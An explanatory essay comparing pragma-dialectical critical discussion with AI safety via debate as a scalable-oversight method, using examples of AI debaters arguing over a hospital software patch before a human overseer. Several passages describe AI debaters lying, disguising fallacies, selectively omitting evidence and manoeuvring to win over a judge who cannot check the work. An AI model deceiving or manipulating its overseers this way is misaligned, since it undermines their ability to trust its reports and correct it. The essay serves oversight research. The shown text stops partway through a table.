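# Staged critical discussion as a template for AI oversight dialogues

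## Critical discussion and AI debate: the two ideas

Pragma-dialectics is a theory of how two parties can settle a difference of opinion on its merits through argument. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed it in Amsterdam from the 1970s onwards. In AI safety research, debate is a method of supervision in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge, usually a person, decides between them. The theory comes from the study of language and the method from machine learning, but both rely on an opponent to find the weak points in a claim.

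### The oversight problem

Suppose an AI system produces a mathematical proof several thousand pages long, and a person who has never studied this branch of mathematics must accept or reject it. Reading a sample of the pages would not help much, because one false step anywhere can invalidate the rest. Asking the system whether the proof is correct would not help much either, because a system that had made a mistake might answer just as confidently as one that had not.

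Researchers call the general difficulty scalable oversight. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the problem of how people can reliably supervise AI systems that become more capable than themselves. The long proof is an example from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which first proposed debate and sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. For some tasks, such as labelling a picture, a person can show the machine what to do. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot has managed one. The proof is harder to supervise than either, because the person cannot tell whether it is good even when it is finished. A second AI system could point out flaws in it, but the person would then have to judge whether an alleged flaw is real, and the allegation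 may have flaws of its own. In a debate, this exchange of criticisms continues until the person can decide.

### Debate and consultancy

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two agents receive the same question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, using a criterion such as which agent "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum. It is meant for training. The agents play many rounds and learn what wins, and a trained agent can afterwards answer questions without a debate.

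"AI safety via debate" illustrates the idea with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent resigns because it sees no statement that could still change the judge's mind. The agents follow one line of argument through a very large tree of possible arguments, rather than listing every consideration that bears on Alaska and Bali. The judge treats the result of that line as evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go players is stronger by watching them finish a game.

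All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is partly because a liar has to defend every point of a false story, while the opponent can choose where to attack and needs to succeed only once. Lies also have to fit the facts around them. In another of their examples, two debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed that it shows a dog, must say that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs a new lie for each reply, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge.

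Counting prime numbers gives an exact version of the argument. Alice states how many primes there are below some very large number, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks the false part, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. For a range of about a trillion numbers, this takes about forty halvings. The judge only has to add, subtract and check one number, yet a competent Bob will win if Alice's total is false and has no winning reply if it is true.

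Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm *H*, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question *q*. If *H* answers alone, it can handle the class of problems called P. If one agent may supply a statement *x* for *H* to check, the class grows to NP. With an opponent who replies *y*, the first agent wins when

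∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when some statement *x* convinces the judge whatever the opponent answers. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. With a polynomial number of turns, optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains both P and NP.

Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, and its weak point is that a person is not a reliable algorithm. They worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no reply that works. They also expect trouble with their principle that refuting one point is enough. A judge who has watched Alice refute Bob's weaker point may still believe his more emotionally convincing one. Whether lying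 is harder than refuting a lie therefore depends on the judge and the subject, and only experiments can show when it is.

Such experiments need a comparison in which the judge has no second debater. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called consultancy. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, which the experimenters pick at random, so the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. The judge and the consultant take turns until the judge has heard enough and chooses. The experimenters double the consultant's length limit so that the judge can receive as much text per round as from two debaters.

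Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. A real assistant, however, may be right far more than half the time, so consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges. That study, which used large language models (LLMs) as judges, also tried "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Everyday use of AI closely resembles this. A person usually has one model's answer and can question that model, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, but there is no rival system to object.

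### Pragma-dialectics

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst began studying argumentation in the early 1970s, starting from disagreements between people. By the end of the decade, they had a model they could show to lawyers, policy-makers and academics, as van Eemeren (2017) recalls in *Argumentation Theory and Argumentative Practices*. They called it a critical discussion, an ideal exchange in which two parties try to settle a difference of opinion by testing a standpoint (the claim in dispute) against doubt and criticism. The protagonist defends the standpoint, and the antagonist doubts or attacks it.

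"Dialectical" in the theory's name refers to this regulated exchange. The theory's philosophy is critical rationalism, associated with Karl Popper, which holds that human reason is fallible and that no claim can be finally proved. People can, however, look for contradictions and give up claims that fail the test. Garssen (2023) concludes in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines* that a standpoint which survives a critical discussion has passed a test but has not been shown to be justified or true.

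"Pragma" stands for pragmatics, the study of language in use. Speech act theory treats an utterance as an action, such as asserting, requesting or promising, and van Eemeren and Grootendorst used John Searle's classification of these actions to identify which ones help settle a dispute. Van Eemeren and Andone, in *Argumentation and communicative practices*, list three main kinds. Speakers use assertives to put forward standpoints and reasons, directives to ask the other party for a defence or an explanation, and commissives to bind themselves, for instance to accepting a premise. Because the theory deals with what the parties have said and may be held to, an analyst does not have to guess at their motives.

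Pragma-dialecticians say a difference of opinion is resolved "on the merits" only when the outcome depends on the quality of the arguments. A dispute that ends because one side gets tired or a superior makes the decision is merely settled. *Theoretical Construction and Argumentative Reality* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2005) describes adjudication as an activity in which the parties stop trying to persuade each other and try to convince a judge, whose decision ends the dispute whether or not the loser agrees. The rules of a court can make that ending reasonable, but the parties have not resolved their difference themselves. AI debate also ends with a judge's verdict, so it looks more like a court case than a critical discussion.

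### The four stages

A critical discussion has four stages, and the holiday question can serve again to show what each is for.

In the confrontation stage, the parties establish which standpoint is in dispute and who does not accept it. Alice says the traveller should go to Alaska, and Bob says he is not convinced. Bob does not need to propose another destination, because doubt is enough to start a discussion.

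In the opening stage, the parties establish whether they share enough ground to argue. They divide the roles of protagonist and antagonist and agree on their starting points, the facts, definitions and procedures they both accept. Alice and Bob might agree on the travel dates, the budget and how long it takes to get a passport. Either can then hold the other to what they agreed.

Reasons and criticism belong to the argumentation stage. Alice defends Alaska, Bob questions her reasons or whether they support her conclusion, and Alice answers with further reasons where she can. This shows which criticisms she has answered and which she has not.

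In the concluding stage, the parties decide together whether the standpoint can be maintained against the criticism that Bob raised. If Alice's defence has failed, she withdraws her proposal, and if it has succeeded, Bob withdraws his doubt. Their decision leaves open whether a better critic could refute the standpoint.

Real conversations rarely go like this. People discover halfway through that they disagree about something else, or notice a missing starting point only when an argument depends on it, as happens with the passport in the original debate. Van Eemeren says that the model "does not describe an existing reality". To compare a real discussion with it, an analyst has to leave out irrelevant remarks, add what the speakers left implicit, move misplaced parts to the stage where they belong and replace different wordings of the same point with a single one. The practitioners who saw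 the model in the late 1970s asked what they could learn from it about how people argue in courts or in politics. Van Eemeren admits that he and Grootendorst had no adequate answer at the time, and much of the later research was an attempt to find one.

### Two kinds of validity

Rules govern the parties' conduct in every stage, and van Eemeren and Grootendorst define a fallacy as any move that breaks one of them. A rule has problem validity if it helps to settle disputes on the merits, and conventional validity if the people who are to argue by it find it acceptable. A rule can have one without the other. A firm's staff may accept a rule that the most senior person is always right, though it does not test anyone's arguments. Requiring every argument to be in formal logic might expose many errors, but few people would accept it. Garssen treats problem validity as the precondition and conventional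 validity as a practical addition, without which the rules would have little effect in real discussions.

To test problem validity, van Eemeren and Grootendorst checked whether their rules exclude the traditional fallacies. Van Eemeren reports that they do, and that the rules also revealed some fallacies nobody had named before. This check does not measure whether people who follow the rules reach better conclusions. To test conventional validity, van Eemeren and his colleagues asked people without training in argumentation theory to judge moves in discussions, and found general agreement with the rules they tested.

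The philosopher Harvey Siegel, partly in work with John Biro, has long objected that this approach leaves out what matters most. Two people might follow every rule and still agree on something unjustified because they share a false belief or a bad way of reasoning. Garssen answers half of the objection well. If both parties overlook a flaw in the reasoning, he argues, they have reached only a "quasi-resolution" and have not really resolved their difference, though it usually takes hindsight or an outsider to discover this. He concedes the point about shared false beliefs. In his view, the question of which starting points are true lies outside argumentation theory and often calls for experts. This limit is defensible for a theory of discussion, but it is a serious gap for the overseer with the long proof, since two AI systems with similar training could accept the same false lemma, and the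 overseer consults them precisely because no better expert is available.

Conventional validity also applies differently when the arguers are machines. Developers can instruct or train a model to follow a rule whether or not anyone finds it reasonable, though they have to check that it does. The judge still has to understand the rules and be willing to decide by them, so in AI debate it matters mainly whether the judge finds a rule acceptable.

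### What a debate leaves out

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) still gives debate a simple form, in which two debaters take turns giving arguments and the judge then decides whether the transcript proves the answer. In standard debate, as Jiang and colleagues define it, each debater keeps the same answer throughout and cannot concede, so every debate ends in disagreement and the judge must always decide. The original proposal let the agents choose their answers, but it also counted a change of position as a defeat, so Alice loses if she switches her answer from Alaska to Hawaii. Jiang and colleagues propose a cooperative alternative in which each AI system may adopt the other's answer after reading its arguments, and both look for the "crux", the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Even there, the systems start with answers and arguments, with no earlier stage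 for agreeing on what they may take for granted.

Compared with a critical discussion, then, an AI debate consists almost entirely of the argumentation stage. The experimenters supply the confrontation by choosing the question and often the sides, the starting points mostly stay implicit, and a verdict replaces the parties' own conclusion. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst devised their stages for people who want to resolve a difference of opinion, and AI debaters trained to win do not have that aim. What would the stages and their rules add to a debate that today consists mostly of alternating speeches and a verdict, and would they help a judge who cannot check the work make better decisions?

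## The ten rules and the fallacies that break them

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst sum up the conduct of a critical discussion in ten rules. Most are prohibitions, and each rules out something that would stop the parties from settling their difference on the merits.

One case can illustrate all ten rules. Suppose a hospital wants to install a software patch that an AI system wrote. A second AI system, Alice, defends the standpoint that the patch is safe, and a third, Bob, doubts it. A human overseer who cannot read all the code follows their discussion and has to decide whether to install the patch.

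### What the rules require

Under the freedom rule, the parties may not prevent each other from putting forward or questioning standpoints. They cannot resolve a difference of opinion that has not come into the open. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009), in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*, explain that a party can break this rule by restricting what the other may say or by denying the other's right to say it. In their example of a threat, a speaker grants that the listener can hold a certain view, but adds that his own men will be very hard to control. An attack on the opponent's expertise or honesty can have the same effect if it makes everyone stop listening.

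The obligation-to-defend rule requires a party who puts forward a standpoint to defend it when asked. Otherwise the discussion would stall in the opening stage, with Alice repeating her claim and Bob repeating that he doubts it. Bob has only expressed doubt, so he doesn't have to defend a standpoint.

Under the standpoint rule, an attack must concern the standpoint the other party actually put forward. Similarly, the relevance rule requires a defence to consist of argumentation that bears on the standpoint. A speaker may appeal to the audience's feelings or to his own good character only if he also gives reasons.

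Most arguments leave a premise unstated. If Alice says that the patch is safe because it passed the tests, she assumes that the tests would have caught a serious fault. Under the unexpressed premise rule, Alice may not disown that premise, and Bob may not exaggerate it into a claim that the tests never miss anything. In *Ten Rules for Ethical Arguments*, Jones, Delf and colleagues give the example of someone who says they have nothing against the neighbours but wants a noise ordinance to help cut down on crime. This speaker evidently thinks the neighbours are criminals and will not admit it. Under the starting point rule, neither party may present something as agreed when it is not, or deny something that they have agreed.

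Under the validity rule, any reasoning that a party spells out in full must be logically valid. "Safe patches pass the tests, and this one passed, so it is safe" breaks the rule, because a faulty patch might pass too. People seldom spell out their reasoning in full, and when they don't, the argument scheme rule applies. An argument scheme is a common pattern linking a reason to a claim, such as analogy, cause or authority. The arguer must choose a suitable scheme and apply it correctly, and critical questions test both. If Alice says that a similar patch caused no trouble, Bob may ask whether the two patches differ in a way that matters.

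Under the concluding rule, a party whose defence has failed must give up the standpoint, and a party whose doubts have been answered must give up the doubts. Neither may claim more than that. Alice has not proved the patch safe if her defence succeeds, and Bob has not proved it dangerous if her defence fails. The language use rule applies at every stage. The parties must express themselves clearly and may not deliberately misinterpret each other, since two people can seem to agree or disagree only because they use a word differently.

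Referring to the rules by name is safer than by number, because the numbering varies between versions. In the 1996 version, which Hansen (2002) reproduces in *The Rabbit In The Hat*, the argument scheme rule is number seven and the validity rule is number eight. Jones and colleagues' adaptation of a 2002 textbook has the same order. The 2004 version reverses it, as shown in ICAR's *Rules*, an entry in a French research laboratory's dictionary of argumentation. The most recent wording, which van Eemeren and Garssen (2023) give in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, also has the reversed order.

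The validity rule became narrower at the same time. The 1996 version required every argument to be valid, either as stated or once its missing premises were added. Later versions require validity only of reasoning that a party presents as formally conclusive or, in the latest wording, expresses explicitly and fully. An argument from analogy still has to withstand the critical questions for analogies, but it no longer has to be logically valid as well.

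The table lists some of the fallacies that break each rule. Van Eemeren and Garssen do not regard even the long list in the theory's 1992 handbook as complete.

| Rule | Stage | Fallacies that break it | Example from the discussion of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Confrontation | Personal attack (ad hominem), threat (ad baculum), appeal to pity (ad misericordiam), declaring a standpoint taboo or beyond question | Alice tells the overseer to ignore Bob because he is an older model. |
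| Obligation to defend | Opening | Shifting the burden of proof; evading it by calling the standpoint self-evident, personally guaranteeing it or making it immune to criticism | Bob asks why the patch is safe, and Alice tells him to prove that it is not. |
| Standpoint | Argumentation | Distorting the other party's standpoint or inventing one (straw man) | Alice calls the patch safe for the billing system, and Bob attacks the claim that it is safe for every system. |
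| Relevance | Argumentation | Irrelevant argumentation, playing on the audience's feelings, parading one's own qualities | Alice describes how hard the engineers have worked. |
| Unexpressed premise | Argumentation | Denying one's own unstated premise, exaggerating the other party's | Alice cites the tests, then denies having assumed that they are any good. |
| Starting point | Argumentation, on the basis of the opening | Falsely presenting a premise as agreed or self-evident, denying an accepted starting point | Bob accepted the test log as genuine and now denies having done so. |
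| Validity | Argumentation | Errors of formal logic, such as affirming the consequent | "Faulty patches crash the server, and the server crashed, so this patch is faulty." |
| Argument scheme | Argumentation | False analogy, slippery slope, hasty generalisation, treating sequence as cause, citing a non-expert as an authority, arguing that a claim is true because many believe it or because its being false would be unwelcome | Alice points out that the previous patch was safe, though it only changed a font. |
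| Concluding | Concluding | Treating a failed defence as proof of the opposite (ad ignorantiam), treating a successful one as proof of truth | Bob runs out of objections, and Alice declares the patch proven free of faults. |
| Language use | All | Unclear or ambiguous wording, deliberate misinterpretation | Alice uses "secure" to mean protected from hackers, and later to mean unable to crash. |

### From invalid arguments to broken rules

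Aristotle listed thirteen kinds of fallacy and treated them as false refutations, which he thought typical of how the Sophists debated. Logic textbooks later defined fallacies as "arguments that seem valid but are not valid", a definition that van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels discuss in a 2012 article. It fits affirming the consequent very well, but not a threat, which may contain no argument at all, or a refusal to give reasons. In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin objected that the word "seem" made the definition subjective. An argument that seems valid to one person may not seem so to another.

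Van Eemeren and Grootendorst returned to Aristotle's setting, a debate between two parties, and made logical validity one standard among several. Whether a move is a fallacy now depends on whether it breaks a rule at the stage where a party makes it, not on how it strikes the audience. But van Eemeren and colleagues explain in their 2009 book that the rules apply only insofar as a discussion is aimed at settling a difference on the merits. Real discussions usually have this aim only in part, so an analyst must work out what the parties are doing before accusing anyone of a fallacy.

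This condition raises a problem for AI debate. Training rewards the debaters for winning, so one could argue that the rules, strictly speaking, do not apply to them. A developer can reply that the overseer wants the question decided on the merits, and that this is reason enough to hold the debaters to the rules whatever their own aims. ICAR's entry on the rules supports this use, since it describes them as a way to impose cooperation on people who would not cooperate spontaneously.

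Classifying fallacies by rule also splits up some traditional categories. Van Eemeren and Garssen's main example is the argumentum ad verecundiam, the improper appeal to authority. A speaker who says "You can take it from me that every war leads to another war" gives a personal guarantee instead of the defence the listener is entitled to, which breaks the obligation-to-defend rule in the opening stage. A speaker who is willing to argue but only parades his own qualities breaks the relevance rule in the argumentation stage. A speaker who cites someone who is not an expert in the field breaks the argument scheme rule, because the argument from authority fails one of its critical questions, even though expertise is relevant to the issue.

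The argumentum ad populum, an appeal to the crowd, also breaks different rules depending on its form. Stirring up an audience's feelings breaks the relevance rule, while arguing that something must be true because most people believe it breaks the argument scheme rule. Van Eemeren and Garssen group this second form with the appeal to a false expert. In both cases, the arguer treats an opinion as better evidence than it is.

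Ad hominem is harder to classify. The 2009 book distinguishes three variants: abusive, which insults the opponent; circumstantial, which alleges a hidden interest; and tu quoque, which accuses the opponent of inconsistency. It assigns all three to the freedom rule because each tries to remove the opponent as a serious participant. Jones and colleagues also mention attacks on character under the freedom rule, but return to them under the argument scheme rule, where such an attack replaces an argument about the issue. Both classifications make sense. If Alice opens by telling the overseer that a model like Bob has no business questioning her, she is trying to prevent a discussion. If she later cites Bob's past mistakes as her reason for thinking the patch safe, the discussion is already under way, and the problem is that her reason does not support her claim.

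This scheme is useful to an overseer because knowing which rule Alice has broken helps determine what to do next, which the label "improper appeal to authority" alone does not. If she has given a personal guarantee, the overseer can ask for reasons. If she has cited the wrong expert, the overseer can ask for a better source.

Van Eemeren and Garssen list seven of the fallacies that had no name before these rules, including making a standpoint immune to criticism, presenting a premise as self-evident and exaggerating the success of a defence. AI debaters could easily commit any of these. For example, Alice might say that every truly safe patch passes her audit, then dismiss each fault Bob finds by saying that the audit was not done properly.

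Competent people can still disagree about which rule a fallacy breaks. Jones and colleagues place the straw man under the freedom rule because it diverts attention from what the other party argued, although the standpoint rule explicitly forbids distorting a standpoint. *Reasonableness in Context* (2014) argues more generally that an evaluator who knows which rule is at issue still needs criteria for deciding whether a particular move has broken it.

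### The fifteen technical rules

The ten rules are a simplified version of a longer procedure. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst published seventeen technical rules in 1984 and reduced them to fifteen in their 2004 book. The chapter with the fifteen rules is also available in Spanish as van Eemeren and Grootendorst (2009), *Reglas para una discusión crítica*. The fifteen rules set out who may do what at which point and when someone has to concede, while the ten are mostly prohibitions.

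Rules 1 to 5 govern how a discussion is set up. Rule 1 forbids special conditions on the content of a standpoint or on the status of the person who puts it forward or doubts it. Anyone who has doubted a standpoint may challenge the other party to defend it (rule 2), and the other party must accept (rule 3) unless the challenger refuses to share any premises or rules. A party who has already defended a standpoint successfully need not defend it again to the same challenger on the same premises and under the same rules. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst borrow this exemption from the legal principle that nobody should stand trial twice for the same offence. Rule 4 fixes the roles of protagonist and antagonist until the end of the discussion. Under rule 5, the parties agree in advance how they may attack and defend and what counts as success, and neither may reopen these questions during the discussion.

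The next four rules define success. The protagonist may defend a standpoint only by arguing for it, and the antagonist may attack it only by questioning an argument's content or force (rule 6). The content is what the argument asserts, and the force is the support it would give the standpoint if the assertion were correct. To defend the content, the protagonist can show that the assertion is on the list of propositions both parties accept, or defend it in a smaller discussion (rule 7). To test the force, the parties check the logic if the reasoning is complete. If it is not, they reconstruct the argument scheme and check that both allow it and that the protagonist has applied it correctly (rule 8). Under rule 9, the protagonist must successfully defend both the content and the force wherever the antagonist has questioned them, while the antagonist needs to succeed against only one.

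When Alice says that the patch is safe because it passed the tests, Bob can ask whether it did pass. If the test log, which both have accepted, shows that it did, he has to drop the point. He can then ask whether passing these tests shows that a patch is safe. If Alice has no good answer, her argument fails even though the patch did pass.

Rules 10 to 13 keep the exchange orderly. The antagonist may return to anything the protagonist has not yet defended successfully. The protagonist may still answer any outstanding attack, or withdraw an argument and replace it. They take turns, and neither may make the same move twice in the same role. Under Rule 14, the protagonist must retract the standpoint after a conclusive attack, and the antagonist must retract the doubt after a conclusive defence. Otherwise, neither has to retract anything. Under Rule 15, either party may ask for clarification,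 and the other must provide it.

The shorter code keeps much of this. The freedom rule corresponds roughly to rule 1, the obligation-to-defend rule to rule 3 and the language use rule to rule 15, while the validity and argument scheme rules split rule 8 between them. The shorter code omits the provisions about roles, turns and repetition because they organise the exchange and do not exclude any familiar fallacy. It also omits the definition of success. Its concluding rule refers to conclusive and inconclusive defences, but only rules 7 to 9 of the longer code explain how to tell them apart.

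A developer would therefore need both versions. The ten rules are easier for an overseer to remember and apply, while the fifteen are closer to a protocol that software could follow. Even the longer version needs additions for machines. Under it, Bob may not repeat an objection, but he may raise any number of new ones, and an AI system can produce thousands with very little time or compute.

### Strategic manoeuvring

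According to van Eemeren and colleagues in their 2012 article, Hamblin's criticism of "seem" led theorists to remove the subjective element from the definition of a fallacy, and they then largely stopped asking why fallacies succeed. The ten rules can show that a move is a fallacy, but they don't explain why an intelligent listener would fall for it either.

Van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser extended the theory to deal with this. They observed that people in an argument want to be reasonable and also want to win. Strategic manoeuvring is their name for trying to get the best outcome for oneself while staying, or appearing to stay, within the rules. It has three aspects, which an analyst can separate although every move contains all of them. Topical choice means selecting what to bring up from the options available at that point. Adaptation to the audience means framing the point to suit the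 listeners. Presentational design means choosing the wording and other means of expression.

Alice can choose what to say and how to say it to suit her case without necessarily breaking a rule. She might mention the test results and leave out that no human engineer has reviewed the code. She might talk about patient safety to a doctor and about the cost of delay to an accountant. She might say that the patch passed 98 per cent of the tests rather than that it failed 2 per cent.

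The parties manoeuvre in all four stages. In the confrontation stage, each tries to define the disagreement to its own advantage. For example, Alice would like to discuss whether the patch passed the tests, while Bob would like to discuss whether it is safe. In the opening stage, each wants starting points that favour its own side. In the argumentation stage, each picks the arguments most likely to work, and in the concluding stage each tries to draw the conclusion closest to the one it wanted. An overseer who pays attention only to the arguments will miss manoeuvring in the other stages.

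When a party's wish to win leads it to break a rule, its manoeuvring has "derailed", and the result is a fallacy. Van Eemeren and colleagues observe that fallacies are often hard to spot because they are the same types of move as sound arguments. An argument from authority can be sound, for example, and an ad verecundiam is an argument from authority that has gone wrong. Personal attacks can also be either sound or fallacious. If Alice asks the overseer to trust her as an expert on medical databases, Bob may point out that she has answered several questions about them wrongly. The same remark could be an ad hominem if Alice had made no such appeal and Bob wanted only to discredit her.

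Some moves also fall between the clear cases in textbooks. People tend to presume that someone who offers reasons is being reasonable, and a party can exploit this by taking a legitimate type of move slightly too far. Ordinary arguers reject most fallacies in their plain form, so a debater who wants a fallacy to succeed has good reason to disguise it.

In the extended theory, a derailed manoeuvre seems to follow the rules but does not, which brings back the word "seem" from the old definition. This avoids Hamblin's objection because breaking a rule makes the move a fallacy, while the appearance only helps explain why people accept it.

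Context further complicates the overseer's task. An appeal to precedent may be legitimate in a civil case, out of place in a criminal case under some legal systems, and worthless in a scientific discussion. Van Eemeren and Garssen note that asking whether a witness is reliable is acceptable in a criminal trial but inappropriate in an academic debate. The designers of an oversight dialogue would have to decide which of these settings it resembles. Bob's record of false statements may be the most useful thing an overseer could know about him, but Alice could also use it to avoid answering a good objection from him.

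### Where the rules get their authority

Codes for argument existed long before pragma-dialectics. ICAR's entry reprints seven rules of "honorable controversy" that Levi Hedge published in 1838, one of which forbids accusing an opponent of indirect motives. Hansen compares the Amsterdam code with eleven rules that James Johnson drew up in 1962. Johnson gave advice, such as staying calm and admitting mistakes, whereas van Eemeren and Grootendorst say what the parties may and must do. Hansen asks what entitles them to do so, and says that seeing someone justify such a set of rules reminds him of watching a rabbit come out of a hat.

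One difficulty in justifying the rules is the Münchhausen trilemma. Anyone who tries to justify a claim completely must keep giving reasons forever, argue in a circle or stop at an arbitrary point. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst therefore give up on a final justification and offer the rules as proposals that anyone may question in a separate discussion. But they add that the rules apply to that discussion too, so a critic of the rules has to follow them while arguing against them.

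Hansen finds a similar circle in the central concept of a critical discussion, which gives rise to the rules and is also defined by them. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's preferred evidence for the rules is that they exclude the traditional fallacies. This connects the rules with something outside the theory but gives them only limited support. The tradition is hardly a secure foundation, since theorists have distinguished anywhere from about fifteen fallacies to two hundred. It also cannot support the new prohibitions, such as the one against making a standpoint immune to criticism.

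The pragmatic reply is that the rules need no deeper foundation than their usefulness. People who want to settle a dispute on the merits have a reason to follow rules that help them do it, and every discussion tests whether the rules help. For some rules, the reasoning is convincing without any experiment. If Bob cannot express his doubt about the patch, nobody can find out whether Alice can answer it. The reasoning probably isn't as convincing for every detail of the argument scheme rule. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst claim only that the rules are necessary for resolving a difference, and accept that people who follow them may still fail.

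The reply is partly circular, because the rules help define what it means to settle a dispute on the merits. If a discussion succeeds simply by following the rules, the rules cannot fail the test. Popular approval cannot serve as the measure instead, and the 2009 book warns against jumping from "is" to "ought". Critics who start from the theory of knowledge would measure success by whether people end up with justified beliefs, and *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation* (2006) accordingly calls pragma-dialectics "consensualistic". AI oversight allows a simpler measure. Researchers can give judges questions whose answers only the researchers know, and count how often the judges decide correctly with and without the rules. A good result would justify using the rules for oversight, whatever their standing in philosophy.

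Hansen himself tries to derive eight of the rules from the other two, the freedom rule and the concluding rule, which he leaves others to justify. He restates the rules as rights and relies on the principle that people who have rights within a practice generally have duties too, and vice versa. The right to put forward a standpoint brings the duty to defend it. The right to doubt a standpoint brings the duty to criticise the one the other party really holds, and someone under that duty can fairly expect a relevant defence in return. The remaining five rules come from the concluding rule. If Bob must withdraw his doubt after a successful defence, he has a right to a defence that is valid and clear, uses suitable argument schemes, leaves its hidden premises open to examination and starts from premises he accepts.

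The derivation makes the code look less like a miscellaneous list. It is looser than a proof, as Hansen acknowledges, because having a right does not logically entail having a duty. Bob could also insist on good arguments while rejecting argument schemes as the way to recognise them. But the derivation does reveal a gap, because if Alice has a duty to defend her standpoint, she should also have a right to defend it. None of the ten rules grants her that right, though Rule 11 of the longer version does. A debate with a fixed number of turns can take it away if Bob saves a new objection for the last speech.

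### What the rules allow

Some of Johnson's rules have no equivalent in the Amsterdam code. He told arguers to say what they really think, to look up established facts instead of arguing about them, and to collect all the relevant evidence, including evidence against their own side. Under the ten rules, if Alice knows of a worrying error report and Bob never asks about one, she can leave it out as a choice of topic.

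No rule forbids a false premise that both parties accept. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst let the parties list any propositions they agree on, including facts, values and norms. The list only has to be consistent, because a protagonist could use contradictory premises to defend any standpoint. When the antagonist questions a premise, the parties check whether it is on the list. If it is, the antagonist must withdraw the objection.

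Suppose Alice and Bob both accept that the test system is identical to the hospital's, when the hospital actually runs an older database. Alice argues, validly and clearly, that a patch that works on the test system will also work on the hospital's. If Bob hesitates, she points to the list of premises they accepted, and he has to give way. Neither has committed a fallacy, but the overseer approves a patch that may damage patients' records.

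The procedure does allow outside evidence. In the opening stage, the parties can agree to settle new factual questions by consulting reference works or making an observation together, and Alice and Bob could have compared the two databases this way. But they would use such a method only for propositions not already on the list. After the discussion, either of them may start another about the premise itself, but someone must first suspect that it is wrong.

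## Who argues, who doubts and who decides

In the hospital's discussion, the overseer decides whether to install the patch, even if Alice and Bob still disagree. A critical discussion has no such role. Courts also leave the decision to a third person, so pragma-dialecticians have already had to fit a judge into their model.

### What a judge takes over from the parties

Eveline Feteris, who applies the theory to law, compares Dutch civil procedure with a critical discussion in *Rationality in Legal Discussions*. Dutch courts have no jury, so the judge decides on both the facts and the law. While the parties state their claims, the judge does little except enforce the procedure, for instance by setting a deadline for a party who stalls. The opening stage mostly takes place before the trial. Opponents in court are unlikely to agree on rules and starting points, so the legal codes provide them,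 along with rules about who must prove what. In the argumentation stage, the judge decides which facts are common knowledge, which need proof and whether the proof is good enough. Finally, the judge grants or rejects the claim and must give reasons, which the loser can attack on appeal.

In a critical discussion, the parties would do all of this jointly. Feteris's judge also acts as a "supplementary antagonist". Even if the defendant never appears, the judge checks whether a legal rule connects the plaintiff's facts to the claim, and every plaintiff knows in advance that the judge will do so. An overseer could likewise keep a list of questions that Alice must answer whether or not Bob asks them, such as how the test system differs from the hospital's. That question could have led the overseer to the older database that Alice and Bob both overlooked.

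A court's judge is an expert on the law, whereas the overseer probably understands the code less well than either debater. Some debate researchers describe a smaller role for the human. *The Oversight Game* (2025) calls the human in a debate a "passive judge". According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the rules of a debate constrain the AI systems and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. The ten rules of pragma-dialectics bind only the protagonist and the antagonist, so a designer would have to add rules for the judge. These rules might require the overseer to give reasons, as a Dutch judge must, and to write down an opinion before the debate starts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) explains that without a record of prior beliefs, researchers cannot tell whether the debate produced a correct verdict or the judge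 already knew the answer.

### Three ways to assign the roles

Instead of judging, the overseer could take Bob's place and question Alice directly, or take Alice's place and defend a view while AI systems question it.

| Assignment | Who can concede | Who can raise doubts | What the human must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI protagonist, AI antagonist, human judge | Either AI system, if the protocol allows it | The AI antagonist, and the judge if the protocol allows questions | Follow the dispute and decide the points that remain open |
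| AI protagonist, human antagonist | The AI system can withdraw its standpoint, the human the doubt | Only the human | Find the weak points alone and recognise a bad answer |
| Human protagonist, AI antagonists | The human can give up the view, the AI systems their doubts | The AI systems | Hold a view, give reasons for it and tell a good objection from a bad one |

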